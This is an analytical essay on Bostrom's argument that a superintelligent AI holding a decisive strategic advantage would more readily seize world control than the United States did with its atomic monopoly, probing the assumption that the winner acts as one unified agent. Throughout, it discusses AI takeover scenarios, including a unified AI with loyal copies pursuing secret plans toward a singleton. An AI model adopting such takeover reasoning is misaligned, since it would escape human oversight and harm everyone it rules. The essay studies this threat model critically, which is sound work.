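# Would a superintelligent winner act as one agent? The unity premise in the argument from the American atomic monopoly

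## The American atomic monopoly and the argument drawn from it

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until August 1949, when its chief rival, the Soviet Union, tested its first. During this monopoly, the American government did not use the weapon to conquer the world. It offered a treaty, which the Soviet Union refused, and no world government was formed.

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) uses this episode to discuss whether the first project to build a machine with general intelligence far beyond any human's would use its lead to take control of the world. The United States did not do so with its great lead in weapons, but Bostrom thinks a superintelligent AI with a comparable lead would be more likely to. One of his reasons is that the members of a human organization have trouble seizing power together, whereas a single agent has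 no fellow members to fear. This reason depends on the unity premise, the assumption that whoever holds the decisive lead would decide and act as one coherent agent. If the premise fails, something like the internal divisions of a government might reappear inside the winner, but they might not prevent a takeover.

### Decisive strategic advantage and singleton

The argument depends on two of Bostrom's terms. A decisive strategic advantage, which he defines on page 78, is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to permit complete world domination. The holder of such a lead might use it to create a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it would have effective control over the major features of its domain,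 including taxes and territory.

The definition is broad. Bostrom's examples in the note include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, and a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced until it dominated the world. Some of his singletons have no government. If every advanced culture came to hold the same basic values, they would together count as an agency in his broad sense. So would a world in which everyone followed one moral code because it required its followers to favour one another, which gave outsiders a reason to join. On page 83 of the book he adds an alien overlord. All of these can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, in which each party acting for itself helps produce a result that all would rather avoid.

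Bostrom also writes that a singleton "need not be monolithic". Its inhabitants could pursue quite different goals and settle common questions by voting, as citizens of a liberal democracy do. The unity premise therefore concerns the holder of the advantage when it decides whether to form a singleton, not the singleton itself. Even if a singleton can be divided, a divided holder might not try to create one.

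### What the United States could have done

Bostrom puts the gap between the first American and the first Soviet bomb at 49 months. On page 87, he describes two ways in which the United States could, in theory, have turned its atomic monopoly into a singleton. It could have made an all-out effort to build up its arsenal and then threatened a nuclear first strike, or carried one out, to destroy the industry behind any foreign bomb programme. Or it could have used the arsenal to bargain for a United Nations without vetoes, with its own nuclear monopoly and a mandate to stop any country from building the bomb.

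The United States would have had to build up its arsenal first, because the early stockpile was tiny. The Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* lists 2 weapons for 1945, 9 for 1946, 13 for 1947, 50 for 1948 and 170 for 1949. The monopoly was nearly over by the time the stockpile reached 100 weapons.

American officials tried a version of the bargain. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, forwarded a plan in March 1946 that a panel under David Lilienthal had drafted. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer supplied the central idea. Under the plan, an international Atomic Development Authority would hold a worldwide monopoly of most of the important work in atomic energy. It would own and run the facilities, materials and processes that bomb-making required, rather than mainly inspect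 what nations did.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an adviser to presidents, to present the American case at the United Nations. Baruch kept most of the scheme but added penalties, on which Acheson and Lilienthal had deliberately kept silent. In his speech of 14 June 1946, he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*). The five permanent members of the Security Council would lose their veto over such punishment but over nothing else. *Evatt to Chifley and Makin* relayed to the Australian government Baruch's statement that the veto concerned him "only as it affects this particular problem". The United States promised to eliminate its own stockpile at the end of the process, once the Authority could ensure that no other state was able to build a bomb (Carnegie Endowment 2005).

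Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing stocks (Smith 1946), and measures to enforce the ban would follow. He also refused to give up the Soviet veto in the Security Council. On 31 December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted ten to none for the American proposals, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the veto prevented their adoption, and by early 1947 the plan had failed.

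Bostrom's explanation, on page 88, is that Stalin saw how easily the other members could outvote the Soviet Union and its allies. Soviet diplomats did complain of this. A parliamentary paper in the National Library of New Zealand records that Andrei Vyshinsky called the proposed agency a trust that the United States would dominate through its reliable majority. But the Soviet archives suggest a deeper reason. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* notes that Stalin had launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and that Gromyko was certain, forty years later, that Stalin would never have given it up. In 1946, a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to follow its own policies without outside control. Fairer voting rules would probably not have saved the plan.

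This limits what the episode can show about unity, because even a perfectly united American government would have needed the rival's consent to the bargain. It is also unclear whether the bargain would have produced a singleton if it had succeeded. An authority that controlled only atomic energy, with no say over taxes or territory, would fall well short of the agency Bostrom defined.

### Russell and von Neumann

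The harsher course also had advocates, including two whom Bostrom names, the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory. Their support helps his argument because it shows that intelligent people seriously favored exploiting the monopoly and could give reasons for doing so.

Russell advocated a conditional threat of war against the Soviet Union. Blitz's *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* quotes at length from an October 1945 article in which Russell wanted the United States to lead a confederation with its own armed force. The Soviet Union would receive an invitation to join and time to consider it. If it still refused, Russell thought war would be justified, and a pretext "would not be difficult to find". After the Baruch Plan failed, he urged the states that favoured international control to form an alliance and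 threaten Russia with war unless it joined and admitted inspectors. In a letter of 5 May 1948, Russell (1948) wrote that he expected Soviet armies to overrun Western Europe and the first atomic bombs to fall there, because Russia would be out of range, but he still thought war "worth while".

Scholars disagree about whether this counts as advocating preventive war, meaning a war that a state starts to stop a rival from growing stronger later, when the rival is not expected to attack. Blitz says it does not, because the threat was meant to avoid a war. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, distinguishes the view that the West ought to attack now from the view that it ought to attack unless the Soviets accept controls, and attributes the second to Russell. In a later reply to Blitz, Perkins writes that the label does not matter much to him so long as the condition is clear.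 According to The Spectator (1996), when a BBC interviewer asked Russell in 1959 whether he had advocated preventive war, he answered, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it."

Russell's 1948 letter is evidence against the most charitable reading, because he also wrote there that he did not expect the Russians to yield without war. Anyone who makes a threat in that belief has more or less accepted war. Still, Bostrom's summary (note 34, page 277) is accurate in saying that for a few years Russell seems to have favoured threatening nuclear war to get Russia to accept the Baruch Plan. The two courses that Bostrom sets side by side were one policy for Russell, who meant the threat to secure the bargain.

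Von Neumann's reputation as an advocate of attack owes most to a single remark. *Passing of a Great Mind* (Blair, 1957), his obituary in *Life* magazine, quotes him as saying, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" If the proposal was for five o'clock, he went on, why not one o'clock? Bostrom quotes the remark in the same note but cautions that von Neumann may have said it to impress anti-communist hawks in the defence establishment during the McCarthy years, and that nobody can establish whether he would have launched a first strike had the decision been his.

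Blair dates the remark to 1950, when the Soviet Union already had the bomb, so it cannot show what von Neumann would have done with a monopoly. Another passage of the obituary is better evidence. Blair reports there that soon after the war von Neumann urged the United States to build more powerful weapons at once and use them before the Soviets had any. According to Blair, he thought world government was inevitable but impossible while Soviet communism ruled half the globe. But Blair cites no document for this, and a magazine tribute is weak evidence of what von Neumann would have done if the decision had been his.

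### From the historical case to a superintelligent AI

Bostrom calls the episode only "vaguely analogous", and the first weakness in the analogy is the American advantage itself. He writes that the United States "may have had" a decisive military lead over its rivals, or may have been able to build one, which is much weaker than claiming it could have dominated the world. If it could not have, its restraint is little evidence of how the holder of a decisive strategic advantage would behave.

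Readers of the book discussed this point in the comments under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group. One thought that a few bombs on Soviet cities, with more to follow quickly, could have given the United States control of the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that if it had lost a few more cities it would probably have sent its troops across the rest of Europe. Both were guessing, but the military strategists whom Russell consulted shared the second reader's fear, and told him that neither air power nor atomic bombs could yet stop a Soviet advance to the Channel. Grace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world in this way, a small group inside it would have found that hard to do.

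Bostrom then lists, on page 88, five kinds of factors that might keep a human organization from using a decisive strategic advantage, and asks whether each would hold back an AI.

Bostrom begins with diminishing returns. Most people would not stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and a state would not risk all its territory for a ten per cent chance of ten times as much. On average, both gambles leave the gambler with what he already had. An agent that valued every unit of resources equally, however many it had, would therefore be indifferent to these bets and would take any that were slightly better. If value instead grows only as the square root of resources, the even bet is worth about 0.71 times as much as keeping what one has, and the state's bet about 0.32 times as much, so it is right to refuse both. People and governments are closer to this second pattern. Bostrom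 argues that an AI need not be, and so might accept a risky plan with some chance of giving it the world.

People also decide by rules that do not aim at the best expected result. They settle for what is good enough, avoid risk as such, or refuse to do certain things whatever the benefit. Often they act as their role or self-image requires. Bostrom again replies that an artificial agent need not do any of this, but that is a claim about what is possible. Whether an actual AI would decide in these ways depends on how its makers built it, and he leaves AI motivation to later chapters.

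Uncertainty strengthens both of these restraints. Revolutions often overthrow the old order but fail to deliver what their leaders promised, and people who know this hesitate before taking a step that is irreversible, breaks accepted norms and has no precedent. Whatever its goals, a superintelligence might have less cause to hesitate, because its greater intelligence might let it see its situation more clearly.

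On page 89 Bostrom argues that internal coordination is a problem for conspirators who could seize power. They must worry about infiltration from outside and about a smaller clique among themselves that might later push the others out, so each has a reason to leave the existing rules alone. He illustrates the danger with a group of a hundred. Bostrom introduces the unity premise when he writes that this problem would not apply to an AI system "that constitutes a single unified agent".

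The last factor is the harm a takeover would cause. Even during the American monopoly, conquest by nuclear war would have caused moral, economic, political and human harm that Bostrom calls "almost unthinkably large". A larger lead would reduce that harm. He imagines a nation that could disarm all the others at the press of a button, with nobody hurt and almost nothing damaged, and then one so far ahead that it could use propaganda alone to persuade foreign populations to lay down their arms. Both examples concern nations. The size of the lead makes takeover less harmful in them, and a human government with the same lead could take over with just as little harm.

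Bostrom concludes at the end of page 89 that these five considerations point to an "increased likelihood" that a future power with superintelligence and a sufficiently large advantage would actually form a singleton. He does not quantify the increase or say how much each consideration contributes to it.

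## Where the argument needs a single agent

Bostrom's inference from the atomic monopoly takes up three pages of prose, and it is easier to see where unity comes in if the steps stand apart. As premises and a conclusion, it goes roughly like this:

1. A project to build a superintelligent AI gains a decisive strategic advantage.
2. Five kinds of factors might keep a human organization in that position from forming a singleton, and the internal coordination problem is one of them.
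3. The advantage belongs to the AI itself and not to a human organization.
4. The AI is a single unified agent.
5. A single unified agent has no internal coordination problem.
6. The other four factors may also restrain a superintelligent AI less than they restrain people.
7. Therefore a future power with superintelligence and a large enough advantage is more likely to form a singleton than a human organization with a similar lead.

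Bostrom leaves the comparison in the last step implicit, writing only of an increased likelihood. A human organization is the natural baseline, because on page 88 he asks whether the factors that hold back such an organization would be "equally effective at inhibiting an AI".

Step 4 is the unity premise. Step 5 is true almost by definition, since an agent with no fellow members has nobody to expel it. Step 3 is easier to overlook. Bostrom starts by asking whether a project with a decisive advantage would use it, and a project normally includes people. A page later he asks what would happen if a superintelligent artificial agent held the advantage, which leaves the people out. If the project's directors still give the AI its orders, they decide whether to take over the world, and they face the coordination problem however unified the AI may be.

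Unity would also make it easier to gain a decisive advantage (step 1), not only to use one. On page 79 Bostrom argues that human organizations become less efficient as they grow and have trouble keeping secrets, partly because their workers have interests of their own. An AI's modules need not have such interests. An AI with "perfectly loyal parts" could expand without some of these inefficiencies and pursue secret plans for a long time. It would have no disgruntled employees for a competitor to hire or bribe. Bostrom adds that the human limits would presumably remain for as long as humans operate the project.

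Katja Grace points out in her notes on the chapter that the copies of an AI program could together be far more capable than the rest of humanity and still have no decisive advantage, because they might not form one strategic unit. A company might sell its AI to many organizations, each of which adapts it to its own goals. In a sense the program would then have taken over the world, but its copies would be acting for much of society. Grace thinks this is the usual outcome for a new technology.

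### Whether Bostrom hides the premise

It is only partly fair to say that Bostrom assumes unity without saying so. His sentence about coordination on page 89 covers only an AI that is a single unified agent. In note 36 to that sentence, on page 277, he grants that if a group of humans controls the AI, the coordination problem may apply to the group. But he suggests that people may by then have new ways of binding themselves reliably to an agreement, and that a group that used them could also avoid unravelling, so it might come to behave like a single agent.

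Bostrom's conclusion refers to "a future power with superintelligence" without mentioning the condition of unity. He uses "power" broadly in the book, calling the United States the sole nuclear power (p. 87) and describing two rival projects that both become superintelligent powers (p. 177). A government or company that owned a superintelligent AI would therefore seem to count as such a power.

Superintelligence does not guarantee unity either. Bostrom defines one form, collective superintelligence, as a system of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind or organization across many general fields. His example of a loosely integrated one is MegaEarth, an imaginary planet with our communication and coordination technology but a million times our population. If one person in ten billion has the gifts of a Newton or an Einstein, 700,000 such people would be alive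 there at once. Their civilization would count as superintelligent, yet the description allows for rival states and civil wars. Bostrom thinks closer integration could eventually turn such a system into a unified intellect, so he treats unity as a matter of degree.

Bostrom's wider conclusion can survive the missing condition because it claims only an increased likelihood. Suppose that some future powers with superintelligence will be unified agents and others will not. If the unified ones are more likely than a present-day government to form a singleton, and the others are no less likely, then the average likelihood for the whole class is higher and Bostrom would be right. But the increase might be small if few of these powers are unified.

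### Four components of unity

A unified agent has at least four features: one set of goals, one procedure for reaching decisions, parts that carry out those decisions faithfully, and stability in all of these over time. An organization can have some of these features and lack others. Each missing feature leaves room for an internal check, meaning anything inside the organization that lets some members block, delay, expose or refuse what others have decided.

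A dictatorship has the most unified decision procedure of any form of government, because one person decides. The dictator's goals are also the state's goals as long as others obey him. But his generals and police chiefs have their own goals, beginning with survival, and much of their obedience comes from fear. They may follow orders closely while watched and still hide bad news. The state's goals can also change the day he dies. Such a state might succeed at a plan for world domination that took an afternoon, but a plan that took twenty years of steady work would be fragile.

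Democracies contain many sets of goals by design. Their procedures usually produce binding decisions, but several bodies take part and some can stop the process. Elections may change the government's goals every few years, although laws and permanent officials keep much of its policy in place. Execution can also fail without anyone rebelling. Bostrom gives an example in note 33, which is about cooperation between allies. During the Second World War, the US Navy's code-breaking organization apparently ignored a British invitation to learn all about Britain's methods against the German Enigma cipher, and did not tell more senior American decision makers about it. American leaders got the impression that Britain was withholding information, which caused friction throughout the war. The British might have thought that the United States had declined the offer, although the people who could speak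 for the United States did not know about it.

In a firm, profit gives owners, managers and staff something like a common goal, although each would prefer to divide it differently. A board or a chief executive can make a decision for the whole company. Carrying it out is harder, for the reasons Bostrom gives on page 79, and an employee who disagrees can leave and take valuable knowledge with them. A firm may outlive its founders, but its goals depend on who owns it, since new owners can replace the board and change its course.

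A set of software copies could be more unified than any of these, but copying alone does not ensure it. Bostrom writes on page 61 that a "copy clan", a group of identical or almost identical programs with a common goal, would avoid the coordination problems of human groups. The common goal is part of his definition, so the example cannot show that copies will have one. On page 179 he discusses the researcher Carl Shulman's idea of superorganisms, which are groups of software minds whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group. Bostrom writes that the members must be fully committed to a common goal but need not descend from one original. Creating a superorganism would first require knowing how to give several minds the same final goal, which he regards as a partial solution to the problem of controlling an AI.

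Shulman proposes a loyal army or police force of copies. After a short period of work, a fresh copy of the same saved state would replace each member, so that the force's ideology did not drift. This precaution would be unnecessary if identical copies always stayed identical. The copies would also need a procedure for making joint decisions once they had learned different things.

The internal coordination problem arises mainly because the members do not share one set of goals. Bostrom's hundred conspirators fear one another because each wants a share of power and could lose it. A clear voting rule and obedient troops would not remove this fear and might increase it, since a majority could then expel the rest more easily. If they all cared only about the same result and did not mind who held power, they would have little to fear from one another, even if their procedures were clumsy. Weak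 execution or instability might still prevent a takeover, for example if someone leaked the plan or a successor cancelled it.

### Unitary actors, group agents and singletons

Scholars of international relations often explain a state's actions as if the state were one person with a purpose. Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, called this approach the rational policy model, or Model I. In this model, the nation is the agent. It has one set of goals, which Allison calls "the equivalent of a single utility function", one list of options, and one forecast of the consequences of each. An analyst explains an action by finding a goal that would have made it a reasonable choice.

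Allison offered two alternatives. In Model II, an apparent national choice is the output of large organizations following their standard procedures. In Model III, it is the result of bargaining among officials with different amounts of power. He compared the three models to explanations of a chess game in which an observer sees only the moves on a screen. At first the observer would assume that one player was trying to win. After several games, the pattern might suggest a loose alliance of organizations, each moving its own pieces by routine, or several players who shared the pieces and bargained over every move. With such bargaining, Black might lose a knight for no apparent gain so that the black rook became the main guardian of Black's side of the board.

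An analyst can use Model I without believing that a nation is a single rational agent. Allison thought that policy is really made by a conglomerate of organizations and political actors, but he accepted that treating a nation as one rational agent is fruitful for many purposes. Bostrom's argument, by contrast, requires the holder of the advantage to be unified in fact, because the members of a group that only looks unified from outside can still fear one another. Model I also assumes rationality, which is separate from unity, since someone who stakes everything on a whim is irrational but still one agent.

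The American case supports different conclusions under different models. Under Model I, the United States considered its goals and chose restraint, so the episode is evidence about those goals. Under Model III, the United States may have held back only because nobody who wanted to exploit the monopoly could win the bargaining in Washington. Bostrom's contrast between a human organization and a unified AI needs something like the Model III account to be at least partly true. If the American government had in effect been a single agent that did not want to rule the world, its restraint would be little evidence about the effects of division.

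Allison chose the missile crisis because it should have been an especially good fit for Model I, which treats a government as a single rational actor. A small group of men made the decisions while the nation's survival was under threat, yet he still thought organizational routines and bargaining helped explain the American blockade of Cuba. A few people under great pressure might also decide whether to use a decisive strategic advantage, and Allison's argument is a reason not to assume they would act as one. But his models are an uncertain guide to what a divided government would do. In *Rethinking Allison's Models*, Bendor and Hammond (1992) analysed the content and internal logic of all three models and concluded that they "require substantial reformulation".

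Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group can be an agent in its own right if its organization allows it to form judgments and aims and to act on them consistently. The group's judgments need not match those of most of its members. Suppose three officials have agreed to strike a rival only if a strike would succeed and the rival would otherwise attack later. One official believes both things, another believes only that the strike would succeed, and the third believes only that the rival would attack. Two of the three accept each condition, but two also oppose a strike, because each of them thinks one of the conditions fails. If the officials decide by voting on the two conditions separately, the group will strike, which is consistent with its judgments on the conditions but contrary to what most of its members think it should do.

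A group of three people that has a decision procedure and can act on reasons might qualify as an agent. But its members still have separate careers and loyalties, and any two of them might work together to remove the third. A government or a company can therefore be an agent without being unified in the way Bostrom's argument requires.

The unity of a singleton also does not show that one agent created it. In his discussion of treaties on pages 180 to 182, Bostrom describes rival powers that jointly design an agency strong enough to enforce an agreement against any of them. This agency would in effect be a singleton, perhaps a single superintelligent machine. Conversely, a unified agent could preside over a varied society. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom suggests that a superintelligent machine in control of the world might deliberately increase the diversity within its domain if this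 served its goals.

### How the other restraints depend on unity

Bostrom treats internal coordination as one factor among five, but most of the others also presuppose a single decider. This is clearest for diminishing returns, which depend on the decider's utility function. That function assigns higher numbers to outcomes the decider prefers, and the decider judges a gamble by the average number it can expect, so the function also reflects the decider's attitude to risk. When Bostrom writes that a state will typically not risk all its territory for a small chance of a great expansion, he treats the state as having one such attitude. A commenter on Grace's post did the same when he guessed that the United States would probably have refused an even gamble between world dominance and destruction, and that an AI with no aversion to risk might accept it.

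A state can look cautious even if nobody in it is especially cautious. Suppose a strike needs the consent of three bodies, each of which decides independently and has an even chance of approving. All three will approve only one time in eight (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125). An observer who saw the state refuse seven opportunities out of eight might conclude that it disliked risk, even though in most of those refusals at least one body had approved and another had blocked it. If something like this happened in the American government, diminishing returns and internal division partly describe the same restraint. Counting both in full would then exaggerate how much more likely a unified AI would be to take over.

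Decision rules raise a similar difficulty. Bostrom mentions agents that refuse certain actions whatever the benefits, but in a group the effect of such a refusal depends on who makes it. An official with a veto can turn a personal principle into state policy, while a junior official with the same principle may only be able to resign.

Bostrom's claim that a superintelligent AI would face less uncertainty depends less on unity. Members of a group may disagree about what a takeover would bring, a problem a single agent avoids. But Bostrom expects less uncertainty because of the AI's intelligence, which a group could also draw on. He writes on page 177 that once superintelligence exists, decision makers would either be superintelligent themselves or have access to advice from a superintelligence. A divided cabinet with such an adviser might have a much clearer view of its options than Truman's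 government had.

The harm a takeover would do is the part of the argument that depends least on unity, because a larger lead reduces that harm as much for a committee as for a machine. So if the unity premise fails, Bostrom loses his point about coordination and part of his claims about risk and decision rules, but he can keep most of the rest.

### A voting cycle

An invented example shows how a group can lack a utility function even if every member has one. Three bodies must choose between a strike (S), a bargain (B) and waiting (W). The president's order of preference is B, W, S. The air force prefers S, then B, then W, and Congress prefers W, then S, then B. These are not the positions that the real bodies held. If the three vote on the options two at a time, each vote goes two to one:

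| Options | Winner | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|
| Bargain or wait | Bargain | President and air force |
| Wait or strike | Wait | President and Congress |
| Strike or bargain | Strike | Air force and Congress |

The majority prefers bargaining to waiting, waiting to striking, and striking to bargaining. This is called a Condorcet cycle. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to assign bargaining a higher number than waiting, waiting a higher number than striking, and striking a higher number than bargaining. The government as a whole therefore has no option it wants most, although each of its three parts does.

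If the government votes on two options and then sets the winner against the third, the order of the votes determines the result. If it first compares bargaining with waiting, bargaining wins and then loses to a strike. If it first compares a strike with bargaining, the strike wins and then loses to waiting. In each case the option that enters last wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the outcome.

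A good reply to this example is that real governments do not cycle endlessly among options. Their constitutions assign certain decisions to certain offices, and leaders control agendas, make deals and put pressure on opponents. If the president alone has the power to decide, the government bargains and no cycle appears. Cycles may also be uncommon. With three voters, three options and no ties in anyone's ranking, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings produce a cycle, or about 6 per cent if every combination is equally likely. Changing one voter's ranking can also remove the cycle in this example. If Congress ranked striking last, bargaining would beat both of the other options.

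The reply shows that a group with conflicting preferences can reach a decision, but not that the group is unified, because the conflict can return when others have to carry the decision out. After the president chooses to bargain, the air force and Congress would still prefer a strike. The air force might prepare for one without permission, or Congress might refuse to ratify the treaty. The president's decision will hold only if the others carry it out faithfully and do not reopen it later.

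In this example, a divided government can choose more aggressively than a unified one. If the three bodies had to agree unanimously before acting, they would end up waiting, which only Congress ranks first. But if the air force controlled the agenda, it could make sure that the strike entered the voting last, and the government would strike even though the president ranks that option lowest. A president with sole control would have bargained.

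### How much the premise matters

A simple formula shows how much depends on the unity premise. Let p1 be the chance that a holder of a decisive strategic advantage forms a singleton if it is a unified agent, and p2 the chance that it does so if it is not. Then

P(singleton) = P(unified) × p1 + P(not unified) × p2.

Nobody knows these values, so these numbers are only illustrations. Suppose the holder is as likely to be unified as not, and p1 is 0.8. If p2 is 0.3, the chance of a singleton is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. If p2 is 0.7, the chance is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.75.

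The unity premise matters only to the extent that p1 and p2 differ. If p1 is 0.8 and p2 is 0.3, moving from certain division to certain unity raises the chance of a singleton from 0.3 to 0.8. If p2 is 0.7, the chance rises only from 0.7 to 0.8, so completely refuting the premise would give little reason to feel safer. If p2 were higher than p1, unity would make a singleton less likely. This could happen if most unified agents had goals they could satisfy without ruling the world, while divided groups tended to hand the decision to their most aggressive members.

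Several of Bostrom's own points raise p2. With a larger lead, a divided holder would also lose less in a takeover, and superintelligent advice would make the consequences clearer. The new methods of commitment in his note 36 might let members of a group trust one another enough to act. A critic of the unity premise therefore has to show not only that the winner would be divided, but that division would still restrain a group with all these advantages.

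P(unified) applies only to projects that have already gained a decisive advantage. If loyal parts help a project to win, as Bostrom argues on page 79, unified agents will be more common among the winners than among the competitors. Suppose that half of all projects are unified, and that a unified project has a 20 per cent chance of gaining the advantage while a divided one has a 10 per cent chance. Two thirds of the winners would then be unified. With p1 at 0.8 and p2 at 0.3, using two thirds instead of one half for P(unified) raises the chance that a winner forms a singleton from 0.55 to about 0.63.

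The American monopoly is at best a single observation bearing on p2. The United States was divided when it held the monopoly and did not form a singleton, but its lead may not have been decisive, and it had no superintelligent adviser or new means of commitment. A group with all three might behave quite differently.

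## Whether divided government explains American restraint

The American government was divided during the atomic monopoly and did not try to rule the world, but the division may have had little to do with the restraint. It explains the restraint only if opposition inside the government stopped someone who seriously wanted to exploit the monopoly and could otherwise have done so. If nobody with the power to exploit it wanted to, a unified government would have held back too.

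This test is hard to apply. Officials may never propose what they expect others to stop, so a lack of proposals does not prove that no one wanted to act. Explaining why something did not happen is also hard. Gavin calls this "a methodological nightmare" in *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy*, when he discusses why there has been no thermonuclear war. The same difficulty affects any account of American restraint during the monopoly.

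It also matters who blocked whom. An internal check would have worked if a president wanted to exploit the monopoly and Congress or the armed forces refused. If generals wanted to exploit it and the president refused, the government had more than one set of goals, but its decision procedure worked as intended, just as a dictator who overrules his generals remains in control.

### Who controlled the bomb

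President Truman had little to do with the first two atomic attacks. In *The Most Awful Responsibility*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2025) traces how Truman took control of the weapon. According to Ross's (2026) review of the book, *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility*, Truman inherited a project that needed no direction from him, and he left almost every decision to his subordinates. His one real intervention was to help keep Kyoto off the target list, at the urging of Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. Wellerstein thinks that Truman wrongly believed Hiroshima was a military base and that the bombing of Nagasaki surprised him. The day after the Nagasaki bombing, Truman ordered a halt and required his own approval for any further atomic attacks.

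Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which gave a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of all fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium used to make bombs. In 1947 Truman assigned all the existing bombs to the Commission, so from then on civilians held the bombs while the military had the aircraft to deliver them. But the President could direct the Commission to deliver materials or weapons to the armed forces, under a clause of the Act quoted in Foreign Relations of the United States (1952).

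Military leaders tried to change this in 1948. Communists had taken over Czechoslovakia in February, and by July the Soviet Union was blockading West Berlin. On 21 July, James Forrestal, the secretary of defense, asked Truman to give the armed forces custody of the whole stockpile. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the civilian secretaries of the three services all supported him. Forrestal argued that split control could cause confusion or a failure to act in a surprise attack, and that the military had to handle a weapon regularly to use it well. He also argued that the military could disperse the bombs so that they would be ready sooner, and that its experience with them would help their designers.

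David Lilienthal, by then chairman of the Commission, answered that only his staff knew how to look after the bombs safely, and that the larger issue was civilian control. Wellerstein relies on Lilienthal's diary for what followed. Truman told the officials that "this isn't a military weapon", because it killed women, children and unarmed people. Kenneth Royall, the secretary of the army, complained that 98 per cent of atomic spending went on weapons, which made no sense if the country was not going to use them. Two days later Truman told his cabinet that he had decided against the transfer.

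The government had still not settled who could order an attack. Royall had raised the question in May, suggesting that the power might belong to the Joint Chiefs, the President or some other agent of the government, according to Wellerstein and The President and the Bomb's *NSC-30*. The National Security Council, which advises the President on foreign and defence policy, replied in September with *United States Policy on Atomic Warfare*, known as NSC-30. It left the decision to use atomic weapons in a war to the President, "when he considers such decision to be required". The military was to plan to use the bomb, but the government was not to decide in advance whether or when it would. Truman tacitly approved the paper.

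Congress could declare war, and it controlled the money. Gavin describes strong legislative oversight of the executive in matters of war as part of American strategy until about 1950. But Congress does not seem to have denied Truman forces he wanted. Ojserkis shows in *The United States & the Beginning of the Cold War Arms Race* that Truman demobilized as fast as he could after the war and kept favouring small military budgets. In May 1950 he sent Congress the lowest budget proposal of the post-1945 era and asked his secretary of defense to see whether another half a billion dollars could be cut.

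American bombers also needed foreign airfields. An early war plan, Pincher, relied on bases in Britain, Egypt and India. In September 1948, military leaders briefed Truman on a plan to build storage for atomic bombs in Britain, which would save ten days in an emergency. Allies could therefore have delayed an attack by refusing to cooperate, but even a perfectly unified American government would have needed their airfields.

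### How divided the decision was

By the autumn of 1948, the decision to use atomic weapons was, at least on paper, one of the least divided in Washington. The President needed the Senate to approve a treaty and both houses of Congress to pass a budget, but he could order the use of the bomb in wartime on his own. Few people had much say in NSC-30, the policy that gave him this power. Butterworth, in *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Far Eastern Affairs*, complained that it had reached his office in the State Department only a few hours before comments were due.

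Civilian custody did not change this, because the Commission had no veto over the President, who could legally order it to hand over the bombs. The arrangement mainly restrained the armed forces, who could not use weapons they did not have. It made an attack slower and perhaps clumsier to carry out, as Forrestal feared, but it also helped to keep the decision with the President, and in this respect it made the government more unified.

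But the President's authority had limits. NSC-30 concerned the use of atomic weapons once a war had begun and gave him no power to begin one. Truman sent forces to Korea in 1950 without asking Congress to declare war, so he might have found a way around Congress earlier. But in Korea he was responding to an invasion. An unprovoked attack on the Soviet Union would have been a much larger step, and he could have expected strong opposition.

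The president might also have found it hard to refuse to use the bomb. In a September 1948 memorandum, the Assistant Secretary of State for Public Affairs warned that public opinion might force the use of atomic weapons in a war "even if the chief executive were inclined against it" (Allen 1948). He thought Americans would not accept casualties that a shorter war could have avoided.

### Proposals for preventive war

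Some officers and officials did want to strike first. According to Gentile's *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (2000), the idea became widespread because planners saw no complete defence against bombers and wanted to destroy them before they took off. The war plan Pincher (1946) and its successors, Broiler (1947) and Crankshaft (1948), called for a prompt air offensive with atomic bombs against the Soviet Union's capacity to make war. But a government can have plans for fighting a war without intending to start one.

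A few officers went further. In a classified memorandum to the Navy's General Board, Admiral Ralph Ofstie strongly advocated a preventive war with heavy use of nuclear weapons. General Orvil Anderson, who took charge of the Air War College in 1947, taught that most attacking bombers would reach American targets, so the only defence was to destroy the enemy's air power at its source. In 1948, Colonel Matthew Deichelmann argued in an air force journal that the government should educate the public about the dangers of the atomic age, because an informed public would give the country's leaders the power to act first against an enemy that was preparing to attack.

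One proposal of this kind reached the White House. In 1946 the military tested atomic bombs at Bikini, in the Pacific, in Operation Crossroads. The board that evaluated the tests, led by Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, released its final report in December 1947. The board wrote that offensive measures would be the only generally effective defence, and that the United States had to be ready to take them before an enemy could do significant damage.

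The Joint Chiefs agreed that the President should consider this change. When they forwarded the report, they bracketed the relevant paragraphs and acknowledged in a covering letter that the decision was his. Forrestal pointed out that the bracketed passages concerned new legislation. The legislation would redefine aggression and make it the President's duty, after consulting the Cabinet, to order atomic "retaliation" that would prevent an attack. Preventive war never became official policy. Gentile recounts that Truman later wrote in his memoirs that war prevents nothing "except peace".

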